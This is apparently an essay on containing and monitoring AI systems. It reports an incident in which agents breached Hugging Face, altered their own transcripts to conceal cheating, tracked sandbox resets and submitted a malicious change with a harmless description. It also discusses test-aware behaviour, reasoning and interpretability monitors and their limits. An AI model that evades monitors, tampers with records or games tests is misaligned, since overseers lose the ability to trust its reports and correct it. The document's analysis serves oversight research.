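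People have already selected AI systems for the wrong qualities. The evolutionary algorithm in Bird and Layzell's experiment kept circuits that scored well by picking up a nearby computer's signal. In a closer example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 less training in accepting failure, partly because staff found that version more usable, and later regretted the decision. There is no indication that the model tried to influence that choice.

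An AI could go further and deliberately behave well in order to survive selection. *The AGI Containment Problem* expects this of AIs that know about a test, because they will probably want to pass even if they lack the property the test is supposed to detect. Some current models behave better when they suspect a test, which fits this prediction. But they may just have learned during training that good behaviour earns rewards in situations that look like tests.

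### Objects taken out and changes sent in

A simulated world can influence ours through the things its inhabitants make. Cannell originally wanted his AIs to help invent faster computers, which would require someone to take their designs out of the simulation. An inventor could influence our world this way without knowing that we exist. Suppose a simulated engineer designs a bridge for the next village and a construction firm builds the same bridge here. The firm relies on the engineer's competence and honesty, and also on the simulation's physics, which may be simpler than ours. A flaw in any of these could make the design unsafe to use here.

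Software is harder to check before use than a bridge design, because a harmful part of a program may run only in rare circumstances and no procedure can certify every safe program.

What AIs make already influences others, though the best-documented cases mostly involve influence on other AIs. Notes and files on OpenAI's package mirror drew hundreds of agents into the attack on Hugging Face. The malicious change with the harmless description was a clearer attempt to deceive the code's reviewers, who were probably people. All these agents worked on real computer networks and knew a lot about the outside world. The simbox is still a proposal, so the removal of a dangerous design from a sealed world remains hypothetical.

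Influence can also begin when researchers change the world in response to the AI. Over time, these changes would amount to a conversation, even if the researchers never wrote a word. Suppose an inhabitant complains about a door that opens onto nothing, and the next morning the door is gone. The inhabitant now has evidence that somebody is listening, and a way to ask for more. Similarly, if researchers send extra food whenever the villagers starve, the villagers can learn that starving brings food.

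Observers can influence a subject with very little feedback. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to tiny, unintended movements by the questioners, and that he usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

Researchers could apply the same lesson by planning every change before a run begins and making each one on schedule, whatever the AI does. They then could not repair a fault that was ruining the experiment. Rewinding the world erases an inhabitant's memory of a change, but the researchers still remember the erased run, and that memory will affect what they do next.

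Agents in the Hugging Face incident paid attention to changes in their surroundings. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents built an automated system to tell one another when their sandboxes reset, and put considerable effort into predicting the resets. This is some evidence that capable agents would notice researchers' interventions, but Wijk and colleagues do not report that the agents used the resets to steer the staff.

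### How far can researchers trust the record?

All of this assumes that researchers see what the AI actually did. To protect observation integrity, *The AGI Containment Problem* calls for logs that the AI cannot directly control. It also calls for researchers to be able to rerun the AI on the same inputs, with extra measuring equipment, and get the same behaviour. Any randomness would have to come from a recorded starting number so that they could reproduce it.

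The records of the Hugging Face incident fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues, working for METR, found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers assessed. Every known alteration was a small and obvious test, but the researchers could not rule out larger ones they had missed. Henry (2026) observes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that a monitor reading what these agents wrote would be reading something the agents were already trying to edit.

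Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity for more ordinary reasons, such as sandbox resets, and an unknown number ended too early. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. This is enough to reconstruct the main events, but rare ones could be missing, because even 1% of the more than 70,000 messages and files would be over 700.

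The AI readers made mistakes of their own. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one. A model from another company might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts with it.

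OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the attack and closed it to researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could question the model or run the kind of replays from which Anthropic later learned so much about its own incidents.

The agents tampered with their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them, so believing they were observed led them to conceal their cheating rather than stop it. But they made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may not have expected a scorer to look there.

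If that explanation is right, researchers get a more candid record when nothing the AI writes in it affects the AI's reward. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle earns no reward for an answer that people read. But researchers want to act on what they find, and if they discard every model whose reasoning looks bad, they begin to select for reasoning that looks good.

### Monitoring reasoning and internal activity

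AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI is doing and whether it is working as intended. It cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers don't understand well.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has used a multi-stage monitoring system that requires about 20% extra computing power. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the wider sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

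Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running.

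OpenAI made that estimate itself, with hindsight, and an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. In June, an alarm had already led staff to the agents' first message board, but the evaluation continued. The new rule addresses this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. The sandbox still has to contain the agents while people decide what to do, because agents can do a lot in an hour. Within a few hours of the first message on July's main board, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages.

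Written reasoning may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, its written reasoning may be truthful but incomplete.

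This has increased interest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language:

1. Researchers record a list of numbers from inside the model.
2. A first copy of the model learns to describe those numbers in words.
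3. A second copy sees only the description and tries to recreate the numbers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making the recreated numbers match the originals.

A good match means that the description preserved much of the information in the numbers. It does not guarantee that human readers will understand the description correctly, because the training never directly rewards clear or faithful explanations. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that preserves the information but misleads people. The researchers still found that the descriptions became more informative during training. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, findings they supported with independent methods. On a separate benchmark, AI investigators were better at examining a deliberately misaligned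 model with the tool than without it.

Lindsey writes that written reasoning may become less informative, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete explanation would let researchers check an AI's intentions without relying on its words or behaviour. Until one exists, they have to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence.

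Henry argues that a model can defeat a test by behaving differently under observation, but that this doesn't obviously defeat a reading of its internal activity. As far as published reports show, nobody took such a reading during the Hugging Face incident. Henry's point is a good reason to develop tools for reading internal activity, provided that developers are careful about how they use the results. If they train or choose models to pass an internal monitor, they may end up with models whose bad intentions the monitor can't detect. In the selection model, this is another source of the error E.

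### Separating those who watch from those who decide

A laboratory can withhold the power to release an AI from the people who study it. An observer who has grown fond of the AI, or been persuaded by it, then has to convince someone who has had no contact with it. The laboratory can also show the people who decide less of the AI's writing and more evidence that the AI controls less directly, such as measurements from the simulation or the results of a test they chose.

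Separating the observers from the people who decide on a release works only as well as the information passed between them. If the observers believe a misleading record, their summary will be misleading too, and the people deciding will be less able to notice. The analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts had this weakness, even though nobody in it was deciding on a release. If an AI writes the summary, people avoid long exposure to the contained system, but the summarising AI's biases can influence them.

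monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a related separation. They note that monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of AI agents working inside these companies. Independent evaluators would therefore work inside the developer and test its claims about those monitors, including whether they cover every internal use, whether they would detect a rogue AI at work inside the company, and whether anyone has good reason to trust them. Apollo Research, the company behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

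Independent evaluators still need the developer's cooperation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they also say they knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about what to write.
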